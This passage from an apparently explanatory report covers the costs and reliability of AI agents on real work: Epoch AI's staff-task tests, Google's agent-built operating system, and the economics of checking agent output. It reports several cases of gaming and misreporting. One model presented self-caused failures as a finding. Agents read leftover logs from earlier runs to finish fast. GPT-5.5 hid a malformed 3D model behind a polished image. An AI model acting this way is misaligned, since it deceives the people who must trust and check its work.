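The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the models against the standards for human employees on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

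In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing had crashed and the report contained a result, so somebody had to ask why so many answers were missing to spot the problem.

Epoch AI dropped one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Newer models still fall short on the remaining tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

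### An operating system for $916.92

Software projects are the closest paid equivalent to the Minecraft run, and Google has published the cost of a large one. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes how a team of agents wrote a basic operating system that could run the 1990s shooting game Doom. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Argon. The work took 12 hours, according to Google's social media announcement, quoted in mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026).

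| | Minecraft | Operating system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 4 players | 93 |
| Time | 27h14 | 12 hours |
| Model calls | About 24,000 | 15,314 |
| Tokens, including cached input | About 1.37 billion | Over 2.6 billion |
| Token cost | $520 | $916.92 |
| Cost per call | 2.2 cents | 6 cents |
| Cost per million tokens | 38 cents | 35 cents |

The last two rows are calculated using Argon's introductory price. The cost per token is almost the same for both projects, so the operating system cost more mainly because its agents processed nearly twice as many tokens. At Argon's current price, the Minecraft run would cost $1,040, more than the operating system.

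Both cost far less than the $20,000 that Claude agents used to write a compiler. But Google's $916.92 operating system isn't one a company could use. It can't do floating-point arithmetic, which ordinary programs use for numbers with decimals, and it has no sandboxing to isolate programs from one another. Google acknowledges that experienced developers would write better code, and that undergraduates commonly build basic operating systems as a course project.

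The price also covers only the successful build. The agents first produced a complete system suspiciously fast, and Google found that they had been reading undeleted conversations from earlier runs. It added safeguards and started again. Google doesn't say how many runs there were or what they cost.

In an essay on the demonstration, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticized Google for describing the system as the product of "a single prompt", because the instructions for organizing the agents ran to many thousands of lines and presumably took people a lot of time. They also pointed out that Google didn't release the code or logs, so outsiders can't check whether the agents copied an existing system or how much help they had. The Minecraft paper is better on two of these points because it reports a first launch and describes a one-paragraph objective.

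### What checking adds to the bill

The final result in Minecraft took almost no effort to check, because the server log recorded that bulicame had earned "Free the End", the achievement the game awards for killing the dragon. No similar log line shows that an operating system is secure and easy to maintain. At an assumed $100 an hour, paying an engineer to read its code for more than about nine hours costs more than all the tokens used to write it.

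Suppose a company gives every project to an agent first and pays a person to do it only if the agent's work isn't good enough. Let a be the cost of the agent's attempt, c the cost of checking it, p the chance that it is acceptable and h the price of the person's work. The average cost per project is

a + c + (1 − p)h

The company saves money only if this is less than h, which means that a + c has to be less than p × h. With the Remote Labor Index's average price of $600, the most the company could spend on an attempt and its checking is:

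| Success rate | Limit per project |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | $15 |
| 15.8% | $95 |
| 41.3% | $248 |

The company would have lost money on average on any project where Fable 5 used its full $150 budget, even if checking had been free. At a success rate of 41.3%, a $150 attempt leaves $98 for checking. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, which works out at about $21 an hour, so $98 buys a little under five hours of a similar professional's time. That is probably enough to check many of the projects. An agent at this level may already be worth trying on similar freelance work, provided a bad result costs nothing beyond the wasted attempt.

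AI judges don't yet work well enough to replace human checkers, though they would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched human evaluators' on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Those rates work out to about 43 projects and 15 projects, so human evaluators had failed at least 28 of the 43 that the judge passed.

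One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking can take so long. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator and delivered it with a crude, malformed model. A reviewer could find the problem only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting the shapes.

The formula also assumes that checking catches every bad result. If some get through, the company has to add the cost of repairing the damage, which can be far larger than the token bill. At the current price, the Minecraft agents' tokens cost 37 cents per program. If an irreversible mistake costs $5,000, one such mistake in every 13,400 programs is enough to double the cost of the work. At that rate, an agent team would make such a mistake in about one of every five runs as long as the Minecraft one.
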